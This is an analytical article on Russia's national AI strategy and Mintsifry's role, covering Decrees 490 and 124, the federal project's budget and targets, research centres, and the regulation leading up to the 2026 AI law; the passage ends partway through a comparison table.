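# Russia's Ministry of Digital Development and the national AI strategy

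## The ministry, the strategy and who decides AI policy

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media, known as Mintsifry, is the federal ministry for telecommunications, the media, the post and government information systems. It also helps carry out the National AI Strategy, a plan to 2030 that President Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019 and revised in February 2024. Mintsifry has been the main civilian ministry responsible for AI since September 2024, but its power to decide policy is limited. The president sets the goals by decree, and a deputy prime minister supervises the work. Since early 2026, a presidential commission and a government subcommittee have coordinated the ministries, and Mintsifry's minister chairs neither.

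The ministry dates from May 2008, but its predecessors go back to the People's Commissariat for Posts and Telegraphs of 1917. It took its present name in May 2018, when Konstantin Noskov became minister. Maksut Shadayev replaced him on 21 January 2020 and still holds the post. Shadayev had earlier run information technology for the Moscow region's government and then digital platforms at Rostelecom, the state telecoms company. Much of the ministry's work concerns infrastructure such as radio frequencies, electronic signatures and federal IT programmes. Its best-known agency is Roskomnadzor, which supervises telecoms and the media and blocks websites. For most of the time since 2019, a different ministry was responsible for AI.

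### Decree 490 and its critics

Putin approved the strategy on 10 October 2019 with Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The decree itself is short and consists mostly of orders to the government, and the strategy is a 59-paragraph annex. The government had to approve a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" by 15 December 2019. A federal project is a budgeted programme with yearly targets, and several of them make up a national project. The government also had to report to the president on the strategy every year and include money for it in each draft federal budget from 2020 to 2030.

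That annex defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, such as learning unaided or solving a problem without a preset algorithm, and whose results on specific tasks at least match those of human intellectual work. The set includes infrastructure, software and data services, so the term covers much more than models. Taken literally, the requirement to match human results would exclude a translation program that is worse than a human translator. That is probably not the intended meaning, since a later paragraph treats machine-learning systems in general as a limited kind of AI.

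The goals are broad: a better standard of living, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with a leading position in AI worldwide. Under them come six areas of work, namely research, software, data, hardware, skilled people (with public awareness) and regulation. Seven principles bind whoever carries out the strategy:

- **Human rights and liberties**, including the right to work and the chance to learn the skills that a digital economy needs.
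- **Security**: nobody may use AI to harm people or organisations on purpose, and those responsible must keep the risk of other bad consequences low.
- **Transparency**: people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results, and users should have equal access to information about its algorithms.
- **Technological sovereignty**: Russia should be self-sufficient to the necessary level, mainly by using domestic technology.
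- **Integrity of the innovation cycle**, meaning close ties between research and industry.
- **Reasonable thrift**: adapt existing support schemes before inventing new ones.
- **Support for competition**, though only between Russian organisations.

The strategy also covers artificial general intelligence, which it calls "strong" AI. It classes machine learning as it stood in 2019 as "weak" AI, able to solve only highly specialised problems. Strong AI would be able to think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. The strategy warns that creating it could have negative as well as positive consequences, because of the social and technological change it would bring, but still makes it an aim of state-funded basic research. The priorities for that research include modelling how a bee swarm or an ant hill makes collective decisions. The strategy sets no specific safeguard for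 this aim and relies on its general security principle. In 2021 the federal project began to fund at least six research centres a year, with strong AI and the ethics of AI among their subjects.

In 2019 analysts at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged that the strategy lacked concrete deadlines, a budget and any means of enforcement. It set milestones for 2024 and 2030, but they found its measures of progress vague. For research, the 2024 milestone is a "significant increase" in citations, registered results and working applications, with no figure attached. The analysts could not tell who led the government commission in charge of coordination, which agencies sat on it or whether anyone had secured the money. They also contrasted the strategy, which gave state bodies priority access to public datasets, with an American executive order of the same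 year that aimed to open government data to private developers.

This was partly because the drafters had left the numbers for later. The annex required the government to write an action plan with target values for 2024 and 2030. The federal project's numbers came in August 2020, eight months after Putin's deadline, in the Government Commission on Digital Development's *Passport of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). A passport is the document that fixes a Russian state project's dates, managers and targets. This one set the project's term from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2024 and named Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko as curator and Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, as head. Most indicators had a 2019 baseline and a target for each year. For instance, the number of Russian papers at top-ranked AI conferences had to rise from 33 in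 2019 to 90 in 2024, and the number of specialists trained each year from 650 to 4,241.

That answers the complaint about deadlines and much of the one about responsibility. The project also had a budget, which the *National strategy* page of the National portal in the field of AI puts at 24.1 billion roubles of state money. The project did less to address CSET's point about enforcement. Its passport assigned monitoring of both the project and the wider strategy to an expert centre that would be funded by a government subsidy and report to the Ministry of Economic Development, which also ran the project. One indicator, the satisfaction of people interested in AI with working conditions in Russia, had no baseline or targets because there was not yet a method for calculating it. The ministry settled how to calculate some of the others only in July 2021, half a year into the project, in an order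 titled *On approving certain methods for calculating the indicators of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

### What Decree 124 changed

Decree 490 required a revision every three years, but the revision took four years and four months, and by then both the technology and Russia's access to it had changed. In November 2023 Putin announced a new edition with more research on generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. In January 2024 he ordered the government to include large generative models in the federal project, according to TASS's *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy*. The revision, Decree 124, followed on 15 February 2024.

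The legal-news service DataGuidance, in *Russia* (2024), lists four terms that the decree defines: dataset, AI model, large generative model and strong AI. The 2019 text already defined a dataset and described strong AI, but it contained nothing corresponding to the large generative model. The revision also added principles, including respect for human autonomy and free will, non-discrimination, responsibility and a risk-based approach. Putin gave the government until 1 July 2024 to include the federal project in Data Economy, the national project that replaced the Digital Economy programme in 2025.

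The strategy also became less optimistic about Russia's own position. The 2019 version emphasised mathematics olympiads and a strong school of natural science, and set 2024 as the date for Russian processors as fast and efficient as any in the world. The 2024 revision, which the state news agency TASS put at about 40 pages of amendments, lists shortages of computing capacity, mature domestic AI products, skilled people and innovative research. It blames much of this on restrictions imposed by "unfriendly countries" in 2022 and 2023. The government's own admission that several of the original aims were out of reach on the original schedule deserves more weight than the same points from a foreign critic.

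Decree 124 also contains the figures that the 2019 strategy had left out. TASS gives three, each with a 2022 baseline:

| Indicator | 2022 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| AI development and operation services, per year | 12 billion roubles | at least 60 billion roubles |
| University graduates specialising in AI, per year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Citizens' trust in AI technologies | 55% | at least 80% |

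The services target means growth of about 22% a year for eight years. That is fast, but from a small base. Even the target of 60 billion roubles was worth only about $656 million when Putin signed the decree. Trust is the hardest of the three to measure reliably, because the answer depends heavily on who asks and how.

A fourth figure gets far more publicity. The Institute of the Information Society, in *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), puts the updated strategy's effect on the Russian economy at up to 11.2 trillion roubles. By November 2025 the figure had become a minimum. The law firm KKMP, in *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), describes the strategy's goal as a total contribution to GDP of more than 11 trillion roubles by 2030. Either sum is nearly 190 times the yearly target for AI services,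 so almost all of it would have to come from savings and extra output in other industries, which are much harder to measure than sales. The government started measuring after it had set the targets. According to HSE, the Moscow university, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko announced a survey of organisations and public bodies, beginning on 19 August 2024, to supply data for the strategy's indicators.

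### Two changes of ministry

Responsibility for AI has moved between ministries twice, first away from Mintsifry and then back. Mintsifry, then often called the Communications Ministry in English, had it at first because officials treated AI as one digital technology among several. In December 2019 it passed to the Ministry of Economic Development. Tarasenko said in Interfax's *Russian Econ Ministry creating artificial intelligence dept* that AI had become too important to the economy for the old arrangement, and that the federal project's aims matched those of her ministry.

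The ministry shared much of the early work on AI with business, according to its notice *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Sberbank, the country's largest bank, agreed to prepare a "roadmap" for AI, which the government would approve and the ministry would coordinate. A new government subcommittee on AI oversaw the plan, co-chaired by Economic Development Minister Maxim Reshetnikov and Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref. Sberbank was also a founding member of the AI Alliance, an association of large companies, along with Yandex, the telecoms operator MTS and others. Decree 490 had called for such an association and given it a part in every revision of the strategy, so Sberbank could also propose changes to the strategy.

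The Ministry of Economic Development led the federal project from its start in January 2021 until the summer of 2024, when responsibility shifted both between ministries and within the government's leadership. Chernyshenko chaired a government session on AI research on 30 May 2024, but by August Grigorenko, who also heads the government's staff, was speaking for the government on AI policy. On 1 August the National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development announced that the prime minister had made Mintsifry the federal body responsible for AI as a "high-tech direction", replacing the Ministry of Economic Development. A second DataGuidance notice (2024) gives 1 September 2024 as the date the change took effect.

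The federal project presumably moved too, with four months of its first term left. Around October 2024 the national AI portal listed Grigorenko as the project's curator and Grigory Borisenko as its manager, but did not name Borisenko's ministry. The entry *National Strategy for AI Development* in the OECD's policy database lists Mintsifry and the government as the responsible bodies. The project has been one of nine within Data Economy since the start of 2025, according to *"Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" National project* (2026) from Tatarstan's digital ministry.

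The handover gave Mintsifry responsibility for the development and adoption of AI, but not for research. Three months later, the Ministry of Economic Development was still the federal body responsible for scientific and applied research in AI, according to a letter from its first deputy minister cited in www1.ru's *Unified AI Research Program to be Launched in Russia* (2024). It was also drafting the rules for a single national research programme. www1.ru's *Curator of AI Development Appointed in Russia* (2024) reported that the same ministry would supervise a new unit at the Skolkovo Foundation, a state innovation fund, to coordinate AI research centres and select new ones.

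### The project office, the commission and the subcommittee

In June 2025 the government added a body between the ministries and the deputy prime minister, the AI Development Center, which www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* describes as a nationwide project office. Grigorenko coordinates the new center, which is based at the Analytical Center, a research organisation attached to the government. Its job is to find AI systems that work in one agency or region and help others copy them. It held its first session that August, with business and regional representatives present, according to www1.ru's *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under the Government of Russia* (2025).

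At a Moscow AI conference on 19 November 2025, Putin said that the government's existing analytical centre, formally under Mintsifry, lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry, KKMP reported. The June announcement had placed the centre under the government as a whole, so its exact standing is unclear. Putin ordered the government and his own administration to create a headquarters able to set tasks and check the results. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) described its purpose more narrowly, as coordinating work on Russian generative models. Putin also ordered a national plan for introducing generative AI, with versions for individual industries and regions, and made the pace of adoption a leading measure in the yearly ranking of regions on digital transformation.

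Putin established the headquarters by decree on 26 February 2026, as a presidential commission. Grigorenko co-chairs it with Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists Shadayev as an ordinary member, alongside the ministers of finance, economic development and defence, the head of the FSB security service, Gref and a former Yandex executive. The commission's tasks go well beyond Mintsifry's remit and include foundation models, computing capacity, electronic components and the electricity supply for data centres, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. The decree also gave regional leaders until 1 June 2026 to form their own commissions.

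A government subcommittee headed by Grigorenko followed on 6 March. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026) calls it an "internal government headquarters" for operational work: choosing priority areas, drawing up criteria for Russian AI models, planning data centres and designing state support. Shadayev sits on it with seven other federal ministers. Unlike the 2019 subcommittee, it has no company co-chair, and KKMP's list of members includes no companies. Gref now sits on the presidential commission instead. Grigorenko is the only official with a leading place in the commission, the subcommittee and the AI centre, which on paper makes him the central figure in civilian AI policy below the president.

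Military AI is handled separately. In December 2025 Putin discussed AI for national security and defence with the permanent members of the Security Council, addressing Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025). The Defence Ministry also has a seat on both civilian bodies, with Belousov on the presidential commission and a ministry representative on the government subcommittee.

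The national plan has moved more slowly than the committees. In April 2026 Putin met officials and the heads of IT companies at the Kremlin and asked for a plan to 2030 with regular public reports from ministries, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). In late June officials were still drafting it. By then they had set nearly 200 AI targets for 20 federal bodies across 13 sectors, IIS (2026) reported from a State Council meeting on Data Economy. A month later a federal law set out the division of powers among the president, the government and the federal agencies, which decrees and orders had defined until then (Interfax, 2026).

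## What the federal project paid for and delivered

The first federal project "Artificial Intelligence" ran from 2021 to 2024, with a planned cost of 36.3 billion roubles. Its passport of August 2020 allocated 29.4 billion from the federal budget and expected 6.9 billion from other sources, mainly participating businesses. At the start of 2020 the drafters had proposed almost 90 billion roubles of direct budget funding, but by mid-August they had cut this to 22.4 billion, according to *Artificially Inflated Intelligence* (2020), an article on the website of the IT company KORUS Consulting. To compensate, they wanted federal agencies to pay for part of the work from their existing digitalisation budgets.

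The approved passport kept that arrangement. It allocated money for developers, researchers and teachers, but none for introducing AI in hospitals, farming, transport or government agencies, although it set targets for all of these.

| Planned spending, 2021–2024 (billion roubles) | Federal budget | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot projects through the Skolkovo Foundation | 5.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
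| Research centres | 5.7 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| Grants for small companies, open libraries and accelerators | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Specialised AI hardware | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Education | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Hackathons, publicity, standards, monitoring and security research | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Later official figures are lower. Around October 2024 the National portal in the field of AI listed 24.1 billion roubles of budget money and 5.1 billion from outside the budget, without giving the years covered. The project was then in its last months, so these are probably revised totals for the same four years. It seems more likely that the government trimmed several spending items than that it cancelled the pilot projects. The budget figure is 5.3 billion below the plan, which equals the state's planned share of the pilots, but cancelling them would also have removed 5 billion roubles of business money, and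 the figure for outside money is only 1.8 billion below the plan.

Neither total is a record of money spent. Digital Economy, the national programme that contained the AI project, spent 145.7 billion roubles in 2024, or 99.7% of its allocation, according to KORUS Consulting's *"Digital Economy" made up the missing 35% of its spending in December 2024* (2025). In December the share was still 64.3%. Konstantin Smirnov, a commercial director at the company, said such late surges were common practice and did not attribute this one to a rush to use up the budget. The AI project's planned federal funding that year was about a twentieth of the programme's total, so the programme could have reached 99.7% with or without it.

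### Grants and pilot projects

For most budget lines, the government first had to adopt a resolution setting the rules for a subsidy. The money then went to an operator, usually a state fund or non-profit organisation, which passed it on or did the work itself.

The Foundation for Assistance to Small Innovative Enterprises, known as the Bortnik Fund, managed support for small companies. It had to support at least 569 small firms by 2024 through four grant programmes, covering stages from start-up to commercial sales. The same funding line covered at least 66 teams or individuals writing open-source AI libraries, and accelerator courses for 580 projects.

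The Skolkovo Foundation gave grants to customers, companies that wanted to try out an AI system and would add money of their own. The passport planned at least 50 such pilots, which works out at about 205 million roubles each, roughly half of it from business. Demand seems to have been healthy. The National AI Portal's *Development* describes one year's round in which five of 40 applications won, fewer than the plan for any year (the lowest was seven, in 2021). The winners included a decision-support system and a platform for inspecting overhead lines with drones.

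One of the project's headline indicators was the number of AI developers that had received state support, with a target of 1,199 by the end of 2024. That target is the sum of the 569 small firms, the 580 accelerator projects and the 50 pilots, and the targets for 2021 and 2023 break down in the same way. So nearly half of the "supported companies" in the target were projects that would go through an accelerator, which is much less support than a grant. A team that went through an accelerator and later won a grant could presumably count twice.

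Hardware received the most money per result. The plan allocated 6 billion roubles to chip-design centres for at least three specialised AI systems, all due in 2024, and another 0.8 billion to a shared testing facility that at least ten companies would use each year. By contrast, nearly a billion roubles was spread across 116 hackathons. Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Fedulov* names Russia – Land of Opportunities as the operator and counts 85 regional events, 24 for the federal districts and seven abroad.

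### Three waves of research centres

The government's Analytical Center ran the first competition in 2021. The six winners were Skoltech, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, Innopolis University, ITMO University and HSE University, according to *Concept for selecting AI research centres presented* (2023) from Digital Economy, a non-profit with the same name as the national programme.

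Each centre could expect about 1.2 billion roubles over four years, more than a fifth of it from outside the budget. In return, the six together had to produce:

- 90 articles in first-quartile journals, meaning the most cited quarter in their field, and 90 papers at top-ranked AI conferences;
- at least six maintained software frameworks for AI, from 2022;
- 24 courses of lectures and seminars;
- posts for at least 30 doctoral students each year;
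- partnerships with at least six industrial companies.

Per centre, that is 15 articles, 15 conference papers, one framework, four courses, five doctoral students and one partner. This is not a demanding list for 1.2 billion roubles, and the industrial requirement was especially easy to meet. ITMO University alone reports 22 partners, including Sberbank, Gazprom Neft and Tatneft. Its centre also lists products such as a tool for designing industrial and port facilities in the Arctic and a method for finding anomalies in magnetic scans of pipelines. Innopolis University reported a software platform for data analysis and decision support, according to Digital Economy's *Innopolis University, ITMO and HSE present AI research results* (2023). These are the centres' own accounts of what they built, and they include little on how many companies use it.

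Officials had mixed views. Maxim Reshetnikov, the economic development minister, praised the centres in July 2023 but also called for a new framework to spread their work through industry, as Skoltech (2023) reported in *Skoltech participates in meeting of AI research centers*. The plan for a second wave, which the Analytical Center helped to draw up, described the first wave's exclusive focus on basic research as a shortcoming. It also credited the centres with keeping specialists in Russia, since under 1% of their staff had left in 2022.

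The second wave therefore went to centres tied to particular industries, and the first six centres were barred from competing. The organisers considered about nine industries for six places because they doubted that every industry had an institution strong enough to host a centre. The government announced the winners on 27 December 2023. They included Novosibirsk State University, for construction and smart cities, along with the nuclear university MEPhI, St Petersburg State University and Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod, according to Novosibirsk State University's *NSU Receives Grant to Create "Smart City" Artificial Intelligence Center*.

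All six original institutions won again in the third wave in June 2025, joined by Lomonosov Moscow State University, according to HSE University's *AI Research Centre*. The competition drew 19 applications from ten regions. Each of the seven winners receives 676 million roubles for 2025 and 2026 combined, or 4.7 billion in total. *Skoltech AI Center won in federal third-wave competitive selection* (Skoltech, 2025) adds that industrial partners must cover at least 30% of the budget every year. The state grant averages 338 million roubles per centre per year, compared with a planned 263 million in 2022–2024, though inflation will have offset much of the increase.

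Chernyshenko, the first project's curator, called the centres "an excellent investment" when he announced the results. He also said the third-wave centres make up practically half of Russia's scientific capacity in AI. If that is right, it helps explain why the same institutions keep winning, and it means the state has few others to compare them with.

### Training specialists

The education targets were large for 2.2 billion roubles. Universities had to develop 40 master's and 10 bachelor's programmes in AI and retrain 3,360 lecturers. About 41,000 schoolteachers were due to take courses on AI, and every pupil was supposed to be studying an AI module by 2024. The largest share of the money, 1.2 billion roubles, went to University 20.35, a non-profit that ran project work for pupils and students and managed vouchers for adult retraining.

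The headline indicator was the number of AI specialists trained each year. The targets for 2021, 2022 and 2023 each equal the 2019 figure of 650 plus that year's planned number of retraining vouchers. The 2024 target of 4,241 adds 1,591 vouchers and 2,000 graduates of the new master's programmes to the same 650. Until the final year, therefore, all of the planned growth in "specialists" came from adults on short courses. This was partly unavoidable, because new degrees take years to produce graduates. But the 2024 target counts voucher holders and master's graduates equally, although they are very different additions to the workforce.

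Actual graduate numbers seem to have been higher than the planners assumed. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2025), an HSE report by Rudnik, Abashkin and colleagues, includes a November 2023 census of universities that counted 3,800 people who had graduated that year from programmes specialising in AI, and another 64,600 whose degrees in other subjects included an AI module. The project's target for 2023 was 2,128, including vouchers. The AI Alliance's first ranking, which covered 180 universities with bachelor's programmes, counted more than 5,000 students enrolled in the specialty in 2023. A student body of that size could hardly produce 3,800 graduates a year, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of an AI degree, and the choice of definition could determine whether a government meets a graduate target. Novosibirsk State University's *NSU Receives High Ranking in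 Artificial Intelligence Alliance Assessment* reports that HSE, MIPT and ITMO, which all host federal research centres, came top of the Alliance's ranking.

### What the publication figures measure

The clearest published results are about research papers and come from two notices by the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, *AI publications exceeded planned values in 2023* and *AI publications exceeded target values in 2024*.

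| Indicator | 2023 target | 2023 result | 2024 target | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in first-quartile journals | 60 | 77 (Web of Science), 137 (Scopus) | 90 | 165 |
| Russia's h-index in AI | 53 | 84 (Web of Science), 76 (Scopus) | 56 | 78 |
| Papers at top-ranked AI conferences | 60 | 83 | 90 | 111 |

Every result beat its target, but the three indicators differ a great deal in what they show.

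The conference count is the most informative because papers at these conferences go through competitive selection. The Russian total was 33 in 2019 and more than tripled in five years. Some of that increase reflects the growth of the conferences, which accept far more papers than they used to.

The h-index is much weaker evidence. A country has an h-index of 78 if 78 of its papers have at least 78 citations each. Old papers keep collecting citations, so the number tends to rise whatever happens to current research. The 2023 result was already at least 20 points above the 2024 target, which suggests the planners set the target too low and never corrected it. The 2024 notice also gives a single figure, 78, without naming the database. That is two points above the 2023 Scopus figure and six points below the Web of Science one. The article count has the same problem, since 165 is either 20% growth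 or more than double, depending on which 2023 figure is used.

It is also unclear how much credit the project can take for these national totals. The passport assigned no money to them, and the science ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences were supposed to reach them by adjusting research programmes they already funded. The subsidised centres had to supply only 36 of the 90 conference papers planned for 2024. They may well have produced more, but the published totals do not separate their papers from everyone else's. Papers were not supposed to be the main point of the project. Realnoe Vremya's interview about it quoted Vyacheslav Fedulov as wanting "AI solutions for businesses, not a pile of papers".

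Alexey Efremov and Alexandra Teslenko (2025) make a more general criticism in *Legal regulation of assessing the effectiveness and efficiency of technology policy*. Both work at the Presidential Academy (RANEPA), a state institution that trains officials. They found that evaluating federal AI projects mostly means checking whether agencies carried out and financed the planned activities. The rules hardly provide for judging the final result, such as whether Russian AI technology has improved. The National AI Strategy calls for an evaluation system covering economic, social, ethical and environmental effects, but they found only fragments of one.

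Efremov and Teslenko's example from 2025 is a draft government resolution on technology policy. Under it, officials would judge effectiveness partly by whether the indicators had grown since the previous year and whether more high-tech products had come under monitoring. Efremov and Teslenko object that neither measure is clearly connected to the policy's goals. They want the government to define "effectiveness" as reaching final results that matter to society and "efficiency" as doing so at the lowest cost, and to set separate indicators for each. This seems right, although final results are the hardest to trace to one programme, which may be partly why officials prefer to count activities.

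In October 2021, when the project's first year was nearly over, the Ministry of Economic Development (2021) amended the calculation methods it had approved in July.

### AI in government and the move to Data Economy

Under the 2020 adoption targets, at least 20 medical AI products were to be in use in more than 60% of state and municipal medical organisations by 2024. A quarter of manufacturing processes and 15% of energy companies were to use AI. There were to be 5,000 driverless vehicles on public roads and other transport infrastructure, and some of these vehicles would also monitor traffic for violations.

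The passport contains some concrete goals for state agencies. The customs service had to identify 12 types of goods with AI by 2024, up from two in 2021. The emergencies ministry had to detect damaged infrastructure automatically in at least 80% of its drone and satellite images. But for nine agencies, including that ministry, the official indicator was the percentage of its own yearly plan that the agency had carried out. The target was 100%, so an agency with a modest plan could score as well as one with an ambitious plan.

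The project also introduced an index of "AI maturity" for federal agencies. A 2024 edition from RANEPA, *AI Maturity Index of Federal Executive Bodies*, defines maturity as the degree to which an agency uses AI to work more effectively, and includes the scale of use as one component. This is close to the kind of measure Efremov and Teslenko ask for. But the passport's target was to measure the maturity of 100% of agencies each year, with no minimum score.

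Since 2025 the AI project has been part of a much larger programme, Data Economy. In April 2024 Chernyshenko promised more than 130 billion roubles of budget money by 2030 for new IT solutions, according to Interfax's *Russia's Data Economy project provides over 130 bln rubles*, but that sum covers much more than AI. The research indicators have changed less than the budget. Chernyshenko cited a presidential goal of at least 450 papers at top AI conferences by 2030. If this is a yearly figure, like the earlier target, it is about four times the 2024 result.

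The larger change is that agencies now answer for the nearly 200 adoption targets that Grigorenko described in June 2026. IIS reported that each agency enters its progress on every milestone into a federal information system, and the Analytical Center checks the entries together with a second state body. Grigorenko presented this as the first systematic attempt to introduce AI and assess its real-world impact. It improves on 2020, when agencies could write their own plans and then report on them, because other bodies now verify the data. Whether it measures impact depends on the targets. If they are mainly milestones such as launching a system, the new arrangement will record completed tasks faster and more reliably, but Efremov and Teslenko's objection will still apply.

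They raise the same objection to the state's plans for generative AI. In July 2025 the government published a draft resolution on an experiment with generative AI in public administration. The draft mentioned assessing the results but gave no procedure or indicators for doing so.

### Evidence from surveys

The most detailed evidence on AI use outside government comes from HSE surveys. They are not fully independent, because the federal project commissioned them as part of its own monitoring and HSE hosts one of the subsidised centres, but their findings are still unfavourable.

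Rudnik and colleagues collected questionnaires from about 2,300 organisations in June and July 2024. About 2,000 of them already used AI, so the survey cannot show how common AI is in Russia, but it does show who develops it. In 2023, fewer than 5% of the organisations, and 2.4% of the manufacturers, did their own AI research and development. The state budget covered about 60% of the surveyed organisations' spending on this work. HSE concluded that the production of AI goods and services was only beginning to develop, and that many users could not find enough specialists.

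Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevskiy's earlier HSE study, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia: Technologies and Markets* (2025), drew on a survey of 2,500 organisations in 2022–2023 and interviews with 93 experts. It found a wide choice of Russian AI products but fragmented demand, mostly from large companies. The reasons it gives include high prices and a lack of staff, and that firms in some industries had not yet digitised basic processes.

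Cost was also the main barrier in the 2024 survey, both for organisations that used AI and for those that did not. The federal project could do little about this directly. HSE's statistical institute, ISSEK, estimates that Russian organisations spent 203.2 billion roubles on introducing and using AI in 2024, about 27 times the project's planned federal budget for that year. The project paid customers to adopt AI mainly through the Skolkovo pilots, and it planned about 50 of these pilots over four years.

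## Rules for AI, from the code of ethics to the 2026 law

Russia had no nationwide law on AI until July 2026. Before that, companies worked under a government policy paper, temporary exemptions, a voluntary code and technical standards. Most of these were meant to remove obstacles to AI, not to restrict it.

### Light rules, 2020–2025

In August 2020 the government approved the policy paper, a Concept for regulating AI and robotics. The Concept planned legislation up to 2024 and put no duties on companies. It favored restrictions only where an AI system carried a high risk of harm. It also listed ethical principles for later rules: AI systems must not harm people on their own initiative or unlawfully manipulate them, and people must keep control of the systems as far as the required degree of autonomy allows. That qualification weakens the principle of human control a good deal, because whoever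 orders a system decides how autonomous it needs to be.

In 2020 parliament passed two laws that let companies test AI under looser rules. One set up a five-year experiment in Moscow, starting on 1 July, in which companies on a city register could process anonymised personal data without people's consent. The other created experimental legal regimes, under which the government exempts companies from specific rules for a limited time.

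Driverless freight on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg shows how such a regime works. Russian traffic rules assume a human driver, but in October 2022 the government let a group of companies, including the truck maker KamAZ, run automated trucks on the motorway. Trips began in June 2023, at first with an engineer in the cab. The fleet has since grown to dozens of trucks, a small fraction of the driverless vehicles planned under the federal project.

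The Ministry of Economic Development, not Mintsifry, drafts the detailed rules for these regimes. Amendments that took effect on 5 January 2025 clarified how to remove participants whose experiments harm life or property, and gave the ministry more power to suspend them, www1.ru reported. For almost four years before that, companies had been able to apply for exemptions.

The AI Alliance drew up the AI Code of Ethics with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. Sberbank, Yandex, MTS and others signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021, and several hundred organisations have joined since. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their systems, avoid discrimination, protect data, tell people when they are dealing with a machine and leave moral choices to humans. The code covers only civilian AI. Companies largely wrote its commitments themselves, and it carries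 no penalties, so its effect depends on whether they comply.

The code's clause on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly makes itself more capable, goes further than anything in the 2026 law. It recommends that developers cooperate to identify attempts to build "strong" AI and prevent the threats it may pose, and that the state control how anyone uses it. The recommendation is not binding, and the National AI Strategy makes strong AI an aim of state-funded research.

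Technical Committee 164 has been Russia's standards committee for AI since 2019. Its 2020 standard on trust, GOST R 59276, defines trust as the confidence of users, and where necessary of regulators, that a system can do its job with the required quality. Under this definition, trusted AI means dependable AI from any country, but Mintsifry later used the term in a quite different sense.

The rules on training data changed in September 2025, when a law on anonymised personal data took effect. Mintsifry can now require organisations to anonymise data they hold and transfer it to a state information system. Developers can work with the resulting datasets only inside that system. This limits leaks but does not guarantee anonymity, since a model trained on detailed records may still help someone identify the people in them.

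A general law took much longer. Between 2023 and 2025 Duma deputies discussed labelling AI content, punishing deepfakes and protecting people's voices from imitation, but they did not pass such a law. In August 2025 Mintsifry and the AI Alliance produced a draft concept for regulation up to 2030. According to www1.ru (2025), the draft was based on a human-centred approach, technological sovereignty and a ban on causing harm, but proposed no specific legislation.

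### The draft of March 2026

Seven months later, on 18 March 2026, Mintsifry published a much further-reaching bill that covered the whole AI market, with duties for model developers, system operators, service owners and users. The ministry invited comments until 15 April. The bill exempted defence, state security, law enforcement and the prevention of emergencies.

According to KKMP, the draft would have given citizens five rights:

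- to know when a seller uses AI to serve them without a human making the decisions;
- to know when an autonomous decision affects their rights or interests;
- to refuse AI and get the service another way, in cases set by the government;
- to appeal against AI-based decisions by state bodies without going to court;
- to receive compensation for harm from the unlawful use of AI.

It also outlined a safety system. Operators would have had to test whether people could use their systems for illegal purposes, keep records of incidents and name someone responsible for safe operation. If a system threatened life, health or state security, the operator would have had to suspend it at once. Federal agencies would have collected data on incidents, carried out unscheduled inspections and issued binding orders.

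Only "trusted" models were to be allowed in government information systems and in important critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies. To join the register, a model had to process data only in Russia, satisfy the quality requirements for its industry, and meet the security requirements of the FSB and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC). The term "trusted" now covered security clearance and where data was processed, as well as the dependability that Technical Committee 164 had in mind.

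Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for an illegal result if they knew or should have known it was possible, unless they proved they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it. The government would also have been able to restrict or ban "cross-border" AI, a category broad enough to include most foreign services.

### How the bill narrowed

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which reviews bills that affect the Civil Code, objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The March text would have protected any original creation that met the legal criteria, whether made by a person or an automated system, which helps explain the copyright objection. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the Council's objections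 to the removal of the rules on liability, trusted models, cross-border AI and copyright in AI-generated works.

The bill narrowed unevenly. A May revision kept the register of trusted models and added a power to make banks use national or sovereign models, with the Central Bank's agreement, www1.ru (2026) reported. By 22 June the government had dropped the ban on foreign models and any plan to require Russian ones in every information system, according to CNews's *Russian authorities change their minds about banning foreign neural networks* (2026). This removed the bill's largest potential cost for business, because companies would not have to replace all the foreign AI they already used.

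www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) lists mandatory labelling among the other casualties. The government left questions such as liability and data centres to later rules.

| Subject | March draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI technologies, with exemptions for defence, security and policing | Large foundation models |
| Models for sensitive state systems | Only registered "trusted" models | Government may require sovereign or national models |
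| AI labels on content | Mandatory | Optional for the user |
| Liability | Detailed rules for developers, operators, owners and users | General liability, no specific penalties yet |
| Incident records and inspections | Required | Not among the listed duties |

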